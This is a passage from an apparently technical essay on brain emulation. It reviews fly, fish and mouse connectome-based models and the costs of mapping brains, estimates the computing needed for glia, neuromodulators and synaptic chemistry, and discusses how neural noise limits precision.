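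*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*₀)

τ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, or falls by that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The receiving neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to rest. With these values, one spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs almost simultaneous input through about 160 synapses to fire.

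The 0.275 millivolts is the only value the researchers were free to adjust. They took the connections from the connectome, used another model's predictions of each cell's neurotransmitter to decide whether the cell was excitatory, and took the other values from earlier work on flies.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only 1 simulation out of 100. The result therefore depends on this particular wiring, not just on the network's size.

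Some of the predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, however, these neurons suppressed MN9, but not enough to stop it from responding to strong sugar. When the researchers activated the same neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

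The model also did well on the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate it.

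### What the 91% measures

Accounts of this model's accuracy give either 91% or 95%. The higher figure probably comes from a test of 106 types of cell in the fly's feeding region. The researchers activated each type with light and recorded whether the fly lifted its proboscis, then compared this with whether MN9 fired in the model:

| | Living fly lifted its proboscis | Living fly did not |
|---|---|---|
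| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 did not fire in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model correctly predicted whether a cell type affects the proboscis for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 of the types had no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%. The model's more impressive result is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm.

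Of the 164 predictions Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Besides the results in the table, these include predictions about which cells respond to a taste and which ones a fly needs in order to feed. Without the test of 106 cell types, 84% agreed. Both percentages concern coarse questions, such as whether a cell responds or whether silencing it reduces feeding. They don't measure how closely the model matches real firing rates, which Shiu and colleagues don't expect it to get right.

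The failures help to show what the model is missing. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory cell on its own has no effect. The model therefore could not reproduce the effect of a cell called Phantom, which makes the proboscis extend in a living fly, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Its prediction for a cell called Usnea was also wrong, probably because Usnea signals with neuropeptides. The model also leaves out hunger and other internal states, and direct electrical junctions between cells.

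*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* may help explain why such a simple model works at all. Its mathematical analysis of the connectome suggests that small, independent groups of neurons account for most of the brain's dynamics, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. In such a brain, an error in one circuit wouldn't spread far. However, the analysis assumes that signals follow the wiring, which did not hold in the worm, so finding out how far signals travel will take experiments on living flies.

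### Training the parts that nobody has measured

A connectome leaves unknown many of the values a model needs, but researchers can try to fill them in by training the model to perform the circuit's task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of the same type have the same electrical properties, and that all synapses between the same two types are equally strong. This left 734 unknown values instead of more than a million.

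They trained the network to estimate motion in video, without using any recordings of neural activity. Because different parameter values might perform the task equally well, they trained 50 versions and focused on the ten best. They compared the simulated neurons' activity with results from 26 earlier experimental studies. One comparison was whether each cell type responds more to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer. Biologists had established this preference for 32 of the cell types. The models' typical response was correct for all 32, and the best single version was correct for 30.

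The model needed both the detailed connectome and training on the task to predict well. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but used random values instead of trained ones, the networks still predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light, but they were poor at predicting which neurons detect motion and in which direction. Trained networks also made poor predictions when their only wiring information was which cell types connect to one another.

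A network could perform the task well with the wrong mechanism. In some of the 50 networks, a neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies responded to downward motion instead. Their average error was less than half a percent higher than that of the networks with the correct direction. The researchers could tell the two groups apart by comparing this neuron's responses with recordings from flies, and the networks that matched the recordings also gave the correct responses for two of the cells that feed into it. A few measurements can therefore rule out some of the wrong mechanisms that training allows.

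This model represents most neurons as single electrical units, an approximation that earlier work supports because many of the cells are small. The exception is CT1, one of the largest neurons in the fly's brain. Its branches are electrically so separate that Lappalainen and colleagues modelled it as more than a thousand units, with separate units for each of the model's 721 columns, which correspond to points in the visual field. If the large neurons in a human brain are similarly divided, counting neurons would greatly underestimate the number of units a program needs.

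### The virtual fly

In the video that Eon Systems released in March 2026, the simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's team includes Philip Shiu, and its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), explains how the team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

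1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from those neurons.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Most of them are descending neurons, which carry signals from a fly's brain to the rest of its body.
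4. Controllers in the simulated body carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The walking controllers had already been trained to imitate real flies. They determine how each leg moves, so the brain model only has to supply a speed and a direction. In a living fly, much of this leg control happens in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which the simulation leaves out.

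According to the Carboncopies Foundation, Eon Systems' chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account is much more modest. In it, Eon acknowledges that its team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and that the fly's visual activity is "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. The program uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. It also leaves out learning and most effects of internal states such as hunger. Eon says its results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

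The Carboncopies Foundation objects to the body's built-in routines, and also points out that the virtual world is so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at any moment. The brain activity in the video came from Lappalainen's visual model, so much of what viewers took for the fly's thoughts had little to do with its behaviour. That model describes a typical circuit rather than the brain of a particular fly, whereas an upload in the foundation's sense would have to carry over an individual's memories.

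Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't justify calling the result an "upload". A few rules, such as grooming when dusty and eating when there is sugar, could probably produce a similar video with the same controllers. The company could test how much the connectome contributes by shuffling its weights, as Shiu and colleagues did in their feeding experiment. Without such a test, the video adds little to the evidence from living flies, though its weaknesses don't undermine that evidence.

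Even Shiu's brain model arguably isn't an emulation by the standard on the website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). To qualify, a model must include nearly all neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent different types of cell, use at least point neurons and work at the timescale of spikes. Shiu's model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Shiu helped to write the report, and the website discloses that he holds shares in Eon.

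### Fish and mice

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, and microscopes can record activity across about 80% of its brain at once. Several teams have imaged the whole brain finely enough to see synapses, but tracing the neurons and correcting errors take much longer than the imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues report early successes in modelling parts of the brain. Models that use some of the wiring have accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls the eyes, and others with simulated bodies reproduce how larvae respond to moving patterns.

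Researchers have also started to build standard benchmarks that score models on how well they predict future activity from past recordings and a connectome. These make models easier to compare, but a high score may not mean that a model has the right mechanism. In Lueckmann and colleagues' test on a simulated fish, the most accurate model for familiar stimuli relied on connections that didn't exist.

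The clearest example of a model that predicts activity accurately without copying the brain's mechanism comes from mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed videos to mice and recorded neurons in the visual cortex. They trained the model's shared core, a general-purpose network for processing video, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. Other parts of the model account for where the mouse is looking, whether it is running and how wide its pupils are. A final stage predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's outputs.

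The researchers then kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts to new mice. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the typical neuron's score passed 0.65. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well.

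The advantage also held when the model predicted responses to still pictures, moving dots and drifting striped patches, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of video recordings from a new mouse were enough for a score above 0.55, whereas models of single mice again needed more than an hour.

The share of predictable variation that a model captures is roughly the square of its score, so a model scoring 0.65 captures about 42% and leaves more than half unexplained. Wang and colleagues also applied the model to data from the MICrONS project, which recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then mapped a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. Scores there ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, or about 34% to 58% of the predictable variation.

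The model could also predict each neuron's anatomical type from the way the neuron responded to video, and related studies used the model to predict features of dendrites and which cells connect to each other. The fitted model therefore captures something about how the tissue is organised, but nothing in it corresponds to a synapse between two recorded neurons. Switching off one of the model's neurons would not change its predictions for the others, whereas silencing a cell in a mouse can change the activity of every cell it connects to.

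Such a model can still be very useful to experimenters. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers recorded responses to 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict them, used the network to design new images, and showed those images to the same neurons. This method can show what a neuron responds to, but not how the circuit produces the response. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku has the opposite limitation, since it models neurons and synapses but doesn't process visual input.

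### The cost of getting the data

A three-page summary of the brain emulation report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. The summary is partly an appeal to funders, so we might expect it to emphasise what money can buy. But research on the worm supports its conclusion, since researchers have had more than enough computing power for decades and still lack the measurements they need. Nobody has simultaneously recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal, and even in the worm, recordings cover only about half.

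The shortage is worse in mammals. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings for the foreseeable future. They think connectomes are more promising because imaging them doesn't require living tissue. They plan to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's function from its structure and molecules, then apply this to larger brains.

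Connectomes of large brains would still be extremely expensive. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, which would require prices of about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. One of its charts shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030.

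According to the summary, a full emulation project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an insect-sized brain, more than $1 billion for a mouse and more than $10 billion for a human. The human figure can only be a minimum, because the budget for the human connectome alone is ten times as large. The largest human sample yet mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of them.

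The premise concerns only the cost of running a program, so it could still be true even if a connectome cost trillions of dollars. A program that matched human performance also might not need a connectome.

### From a fly's brain to a human one

The brain emulation report also estimates the computing power needed to run these models, but its two versions give different figures. The full text assumes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, for models with one to five compartments. That comes to around 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse, and the same rate for 86 billion human neurons would give 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues give much higher figures on the website, with 5×10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for a mouse and about 10^19 for a human, which is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

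Even the higher estimate is feasible, since about 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators could supply 10^19 FLOP/s at peak speed. The website puts the memory needed for a human brain at 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes, which would take 5,000 to 16,000 B200s. Moving data between so many chips would slow the model down, so running it in real time might take considerably more of them.

All these estimates assume that models with simple neurons are good enough. In the fly, models that treat each neuron as a single unit predicted which cells take part in feeding and grooming and, after training, how most cells in the motion circuit respond. This makes it more likely that a program can leave out most of what happens inside a neuron. If these models had failed even with good wiring data, low estimates for the human brain would be harder to believe.

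The evidence is weaker for humans because many fly neurons are small, and because CT1 shows that a large neuron may need many units. If each human neuron needed 100 units instead of one, and each unit needed the report's lowest allowance of 0.3 million FLOP/s, the total would rise from about 3×10^16 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. We can't tell from the fly experiments which total is closer to the truth.

The connectome model of the worm did poorly because it lacked information, not computing power. When Randi and colleagues replaced assumptions based on anatomy with measured responses, their predictions improved, and the resulting simulation was light enough for them to offer an interactive version online. A brain can therefore be hard to copy even if simulating it takes little computing power.

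Learning is the biggest difference between these successes and human thought. Neither fly model changes its connections with experience while running, and feeding and grooming are short, mostly innate responses. People solve hard problems by drawing on memory and learning as they work, and the amount of computation this takes is one of the largest uncertainties in Carlsmith's estimate. Real flies can also learn, for example to associate a smell with food. A whole-brain model that learned such associations at the same rate as living flies, and made the same mistakes, would be much better evidence about how much computation a human brain requires than another model of a reflex.

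## Whether chemistry, glia and molecules inside cells must be simulated

The fly models that did well leave out hunger, neuropeptides and every cell that isn't a neuron. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that any viable emulation must also include some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in the wiring.

Researchers who find that a process is active during a behaviour have shown only that it takes part. To show that it is necessary, they have to block it without changing anything else and see the behaviour fail. Even then, a program may have to reproduce only the effect of the process, not the chemistry behind it.

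### Signals that bypass synapses

Neuromodulators include noradrenaline, dopamine and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A neuron can release them away from its synapses, and they diffuse through the tissue to any cell with a matching receptor.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the possible peptide signals in the worm. Earlier laboratory tests of 55,384 pairings of peptides and receptors had found 461 in which the peptide activated the receptor. The researchers kept the pairings in which the receptor responded to low concentrations, which left 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. They then used gene-expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and receptor. In the stricter of their two main maps, they counted a link only if the two neurons had fibres in the same bundle.

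Even so, the map contains 34% of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only 5% of the peptide links join neurons that also share a synapse. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had found a similar separation between peptide links and synapses with fewer peptides.

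These are potential signals, since a cell can have the gene for a peptide without releasing enough of it to affect its neighbours. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite stronger evidence from genetic studies, in which worms with mutations in several of these peptides moved abnormally. This suggests that normal movement depends on those peptides. Nobody has done a comparable test for most of the map's roughly 31,000 links.

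If a peptide spreads through a whole region, a program may not have to compute each link separately. It can store one concentration for the region and have every neuron with the right receptor respond to it.

### Astrocytes that make a fish give up

Astrocytes are glia with fine branches that surround synapses. They don't fire spikes, but their internal calcium level rises and falls. The best evidence that they can control behaviour comes from zebrafish larvae, which normally swim to hold their position when the scene around them moves. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put larvae in a virtual world where swimming had no effect. The fish eventually stopped trying for tens of seconds. Calcium built up in their radial astrocytes as failed attempts accumulated, and artificially activating these cells was enough to suppress swimming.

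Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the astrocytes do this:

1. Failed swimming activates neurons that release noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), and the fish at first swims harder.
2. Noradrenaline raises calcium in the astrocytes, which release the molecule ATP.
3. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP into adenosine.
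4. Adenosine activates neurons in the hindbrain that suppress swimming.

The researchers interfered with most of these steps. A drug that blocks the astrocytes' response to noradrenaline left the initial burst of effort intact but reduced giving up in 14 fish compared with 16 untreated fish. Drugs also act on other cells, so the team engineered fish whose astrocytes pumped calcium out of the cell. These fish released less ATP and stayed passive for less time. Blocking one of the enzymes that make adenosine also reduced giving up, as did caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors.

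This is good evidence that the astrocyte signal is necessary for the normal response. The signal may not be the whole cause, since caffeine left some activity in the swim-suppressing neurons. The researchers suggest that the drug may not have fully blocked the receptors, or that another mechanism contributes.

A companion study, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found a very similar pathway in slices of mouse hippocampus. Noradrenaline normally weakens the synapses there. It still did so after the researchers deleted its receptor from neurons, but not after they deleted the receptor from astrocytes. Neither deletion was complete, but the astrocyte deletion abolished the effect even though it removed less of the gene than the neuronal deletion did. The experiment therefore shows that astrocytes are necessary for this change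 in the synapses, but it couldn't test effects on behaviour because it used slices of tissue.

Flies may use a related mechanism. According to the review *More Than Mortar*, a chemical similar to noradrenaline activates astrocytes in fruit-fly larvae, and these astrocytes then inhibit nearby dopamine neurons. The larvae need this pathway to respond normally to chemicals and to being startled.

A model without astrocytes would be missing something that these animals need, but the missing part could be simple. As an illustration, let *A* be the accumulated evidence of failure:

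d*A*/d*t* = *f* − *A*/τ

Here *f* is the rate of failed attempts and τ is a time constant of tens of seconds. In the model, the fish stops swimming when *A* passes a threshold. This equation could reproduce the delay without representing ATP, the enzymes or calcium. It couldn't predict what caffeine does to the fish, so a pharmacologist would need a more detailed model.

### Electric fields between cells

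When many neurons are active together, the currents around them create an electric field, which slightly changes the voltage of neighbouring cells. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex while recording from individual neurons. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts, too little to make a resting neuron fire. But they strongly affected the timing of spikes in neurons already firing, especially when the field varied fewer than eight times a second.

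Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues reported in 2019 that slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus crossed a complete cut through the tissue, as long as the two pieces were very close together. No synapse could have carried the signal across the cut. Applying an opposing electric field could block the waves.

These results show that fields can influence neurons and, in some conditions, carry a wave without synapses. They don't show that an animal needs the fields to perceive, remember or decide. That would be hard to test, because the field comes from the same currents that neurons use to signal. Researchers would have to cancel the field in a behaving animal while leaving those currents almost unchanged.

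### Memory stored inside a cell

Most brain models store what they learn in synaptic weights. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found a form of learning that is hard to explain this way. They studied Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellar cortex, in ferrets. They repeatedly stimulated one input to a cell, a set of fibres, and then a second input a fixed fraction of a second later. After training, the first input alone made the cell pause its firing, and the timing of the pause matched the learned interval.

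The researchers tested whether a network of other neurons supplied the timing, for example by sending the Purkinje cell different signals at different moments. They directly stimulated the fibres that connect to the cell, so that the input contained no information about the interval, and used drugs to block nearby inhibitory cells. The timed pause remained, so they concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell.

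The experiment shows that a single cell can learn an interval, which a weighted sum with a threshold cannot do. It doesn't identify the molecules that store the interval or show that an animal needs this mechanism to time its movements, although animals rely on the cerebellum to learn well-timed blinks. A programmer could add the function with little computation by storing a delay and scheduling a pause when the input arrives.

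In a 2023 review, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman asks whether something more stable than synapses might store memories, since synapses change and disappear over time while memories can last for years. The evidence he discusses includes flatworms that seemed to retain training after losing and regrowing their heads, and sea slugs that became more sensitive to touch after researchers injected them with RNA from trained slugs. He proposes that molecules inside cells store a general model of the world, while synapses store the conclusions the brain draws from that model about its current situation.

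This theory has not been established. The animal experiments involve simple forms of learning, and an injection of RNA could make neurons more excitable without transferring a specific memory. It is also unclear how a cell would store detailed information in molecules and retrieve it quickly enough to use.

Other evidence suggests that long-term memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, and according to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. The memories must therefore persist in some physical structure, but this could be the wiring, the strengths of synapses or molecules inside cells.

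### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about where that structure is. Responses came from 33 researchers who study the physical basis of memory and 279 people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12.1% and 7.3%, and 230 of the 312 respondents finished the survey. The invitations didn't reveal the specific questions, which reduces the risk that people with strong views on them were more likely to respond.

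In one survey question, 70.5% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the basis of long-term memory "primarily consists of lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and ensembles of synaptic strengths", rather than molecular or subcellular details. The wording may have encouraged agreement, because the question opened with a statement that some neuroscientists hold this view and cited a paper in its favour, without giving the opposing case.

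Respondents were more divided about whether anyone could read a memory from a brain's structure. Of those surveyed, 45.6% agreed that a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, could in principle be used to extract at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed. A majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This is compatible with the 70.5% result, because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors.

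The survey then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemicals and cold, a method that stops all activity but keeps the structure. The median probability that it would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories was 41%, but respondents disagreed, with answers clustering around 10% and 75%. Memory researchers gave a median of 30% and the conference group gave 50%, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

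These answers are evidence of what neuroscientists believe and only indirectly of how memory works. They support giving substantial weight both to the view that wiring and synaptic strengths are enough and to the view that a model of a particular brain also needs molecular data.

### What a slow process costs to run

The computing power needed for any of these processes is

number of elements × updates per second × FLOP per update.

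A program might update a neuron's voltage a thousand times a second, but a process that takes tens of seconds may need only one update a second. Such a process can therefore be essential and still add little to the total computation.

The table gives rough computing requirements for a human brain. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, and humans have a similar number, so allowing 100 types per neuron is generous. Lefton and colleagues say that each astrocyte reaches about 10^5 synapses. At that rate, 10^10 astrocytes would cover even the high estimate of 10^15 synapses. For chemicals and fields, the calculation divides the brain into 10^10 cubes, each about 50 micrometres across. The update rates and FLOP per update are guesses.

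| Process | Elements | Updates per second | FLOP per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 receptor types on each neuron | 10^13 | 1 | 10 | 10^14 |
| 100 chemicals spreading through the tissue | 10^12 | 1 | 10 | 10^13 |
| Astrocytes, each as one unit | 10^10 | 10 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Electric field in each cube | 10^10 | 100 | 100 | 10^14 |
| Effect of the field on each neuron | 10^11 | 100 | 10 | 10^14 |

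Together these come to about 3×10^14 FLOP/s, less than a third of the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain. Simulating changes in synaptic strength, such as those adenosine causes, would take about one extra multiplication per arriving spike, which fits within his allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

Simulating these processes in finer spatial detail could take much more computation. If every astrocyte had 1,000 independent compartments, simulating the astrocytes alone would take 10^16 FLOP/s. The field calculation would also need more operations if the rapid, local fields around single spikes mattered.

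Chemistry inside synapses is a bigger problem because there are so many of them. Suppose each of 10^14 synapses has *N* molecular quantities that a program must follow, and each update of one quantity takes 10 FLOP. With *r* updates per second, the cost is

10^14 × *N* × *r* × 10 = 10^15 × *N* × *r* FLOP/s.

The number of quantities at which this chemistry would match the rest of the budget depends on how often they need updating:

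| How often each quantity needs updating | *N* that costs 10^15 FLOP/s | *N* that costs 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| Once a minute | 60 | 6,000 |
| Once a second | 1 | 100 |
| Once a millisecond | less than 1 | less than 1 |

With 10^15 synapses, these thresholds would be ten times lower. Updating even one quantity per synapse once a second would take as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain, and updating more than 100 would exceed the top of his mechanistic range. Slow chemistry therefore needs little computation if it involves whole cells or regions, but it can account for most of the total if every synapse has its own chemistry.

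A program can avoid some of this work if a chemical simply decays between spikes. The chemical's level after time *t* is its earlier level multiplied by e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is its time constant, so the program can calculate the level only when the next spike arrives. Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOP per spike for learning would cover ten such chemicals at 10 FLOP each. This shortcut may fail if the chemicals react with one another in ways that have no simple formula.

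A molecular state that never changes needs no updates, but the program still has to store it. Storing 100 one-byte states for each of 10^14 synapses would take 10,000 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 50,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators. The program could keep values it needs only once an hour on disks, which are much cheaper.

### Easy to run but hard to measure

For the worm, missing measurements have already been a bigger obstacle than computing power. Molecules inside synapses could make measurement an even bigger obstacle, relative to computing power, for a human brain. Suppose each of 10^14 synapses has ten relevant molecular quantities that change slowly enough to need updating only once a minute. Simulating them would take less than 2×10^14 FLOP/s, but copying a particular person's brain would require 10^15 measurements. A machine that made a million measurements a second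 would need 32 years.

The measurement is harder if the missing information differs from brain to brain. Researchers had to work out only once which peptides activate which of the worm's receptors, because the results apply to any worm. The equation for giving up might likewise have similar parameters in most zebrafish. But if molecules store an individual's memories, researchers would have to measure them in that individual's brain.

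Better imaging will help with only some of this. Schons describes methods that swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size and label neurons with coloured antibodies. He thinks they could be used to map a mouse's wiring in about five years for $100 million. Antibodies can also reveal other proteins, but each additional protein requires more staining and imaging, and a protein's location may not show its state.

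Preserved tissue also doesn't record how the cells behaved when alive. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents how likely an emulation would be to reproduce an animal's memories if its makers had a map of the animal's preserved brain but recordings only from other members of its species. The median answer was 40%. It rose to 62% if the makers also had recordings from the animal itself, so many respondents expected a structural map to miss something important about the individual.

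A program that only has to match human task performance doesn't need anyone's personal memories. Its developers could add slow variables wherever doing so improved performance and set their values by training, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the unmeasured properties of the fly's visual system. Hidden molecular states would therefore be a much greater obstacle to emulating a particular person than to building a machine that can do what people do.

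## How much precision survives noise in the brain

Every estimate of computing requirements so far has assumed that a program can store a voltage or a synapse's strength as a short number, often a single byte. That assumption would fail for a brain that relied on unlimited precision, as Siegelmann's non-computable networks do. But if noise blurs each quantity, the digits below the level of the noise carry no information, and a program can drop them. The amount of noise therefore affects both whether a brain is computable and how much memory and arithmetic a copy of it needs.

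Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how much information a noisy signal can carry. If the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and successive readings are independent, one reading can carry at most

*C* = ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits,

where *S* is the variance of the signal and *N* is the variance of the noise. Suppose that a neuron's inputs move its voltage up and down with a standard deviation of 6 millivolts, and that noise adds a standard deviation of 3 millivolts. Then *S*/*N* = 36/9 = 4 and *C* is about 1.2 bits, which is enough to distinguish little more than two levels. With a thousand times less noise, the capacity would still be only 11 bits. It is infinite only if there is no noise at all.

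A program needs somewhat more precision than this, because rounding adds errors. An 8-bit number can divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of about 0.4 millivolts, and rounding to the nearest step would increase noise of 3 millivolts by less than 0.1%. But in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, a single spike changes the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, and 8-bit rounding would erase that change. A 16-bit number has steps of 0.0015 millivolts, which are small enough to preserve it.

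### When spikes are reliable

Shadlen and Newsome (1995), in *Is there a signal in the noise?*, asked whether the exact times of a neuron's spikes carry information or reflect random variation around an underlying firing rate.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether the process that turns a current into spikes adds random variation. They repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, using drugs to block signals from other cells. When they held the current constant for 0.9 seconds, the time of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds, but the time of the last varied by 31 milliseconds, because small differences in the gaps between spikes added up. When the current fluctuated as it does in a living brain, the cells could repeat nearly all their spikes to within a millisecond. A sharp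 rise in current makes a cell fire at a particular moment, so earlier timing errors don't accumulate.

The experiment left out synapses, which are much less reliable. A spike that arrives at a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that the chance of release at synapses between certain large cortical cells is about 50% in slices and perhaps 10% in a living animal.

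London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from living rats, in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be nearly 800 extra spikes at the next step and 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition presumably prevents this growth, but the pattern of spikes will still have changed.

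London and colleagues calculated from this amplification that each cell's voltage must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a way that carries no information. A brain could still compute reliably if it used firing rates instead of exact spike times, or if many cells fired together and produced large, fast jumps in voltage. Such jumps were very rare in the recordings, so the researchers concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on rates.

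Other recordings suggest that timing matters more than this. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some of the apparent noise in experiments that track movement less closely may come from the animal's behaviour. A review, *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, describes recordings from living animals in which quiet periods alternate with large, brief jumps in voltage, as synchronised input would produce.

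A single cell can affect behaviour. According to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, rodents can detect when an experimenter makes one neuron in the whisker area fire a rapid burst. But a burst is a much stronger signal than one extra spike.

Whether precise spike times or only firing rates matter makes less difference to a program than to neuroscience. If spike times matter to the millisecond, the program needs time steps of a millisecond or less, which two of the three neuron models in Carlsmith's estimate already use. If only rates matter, it may be able to use longer steps. A spike that could fall in any of 100 one-millisecond slots carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits.

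### How many sizes a synapse can have

Many synapses sit on spines, which are small bumps on a dendrite, and larger spines have stronger synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used spine size to estimate how precisely a brain sets synaptic strength in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They found 17 pairs of spines where one axon contacted the same dendrite twice, in a tiny block of rat hippocampus and tissue from two other animals. The two synapses in each pair had received the same spikes, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

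Spine volumes ranged over a factor of 60, but within a typical pair the standard deviation was only 8.3% of the average. Bartol and colleagues calculated that the range has room for 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time. Since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits in its size.

It may seem odd that such unreliable synapses have such precise sizes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the cell averages over many spikes. If each spike has a probability *p* of releasing neurotransmitter, the number of spikes needed to bring the relative variation down to CV is

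*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × CV²).

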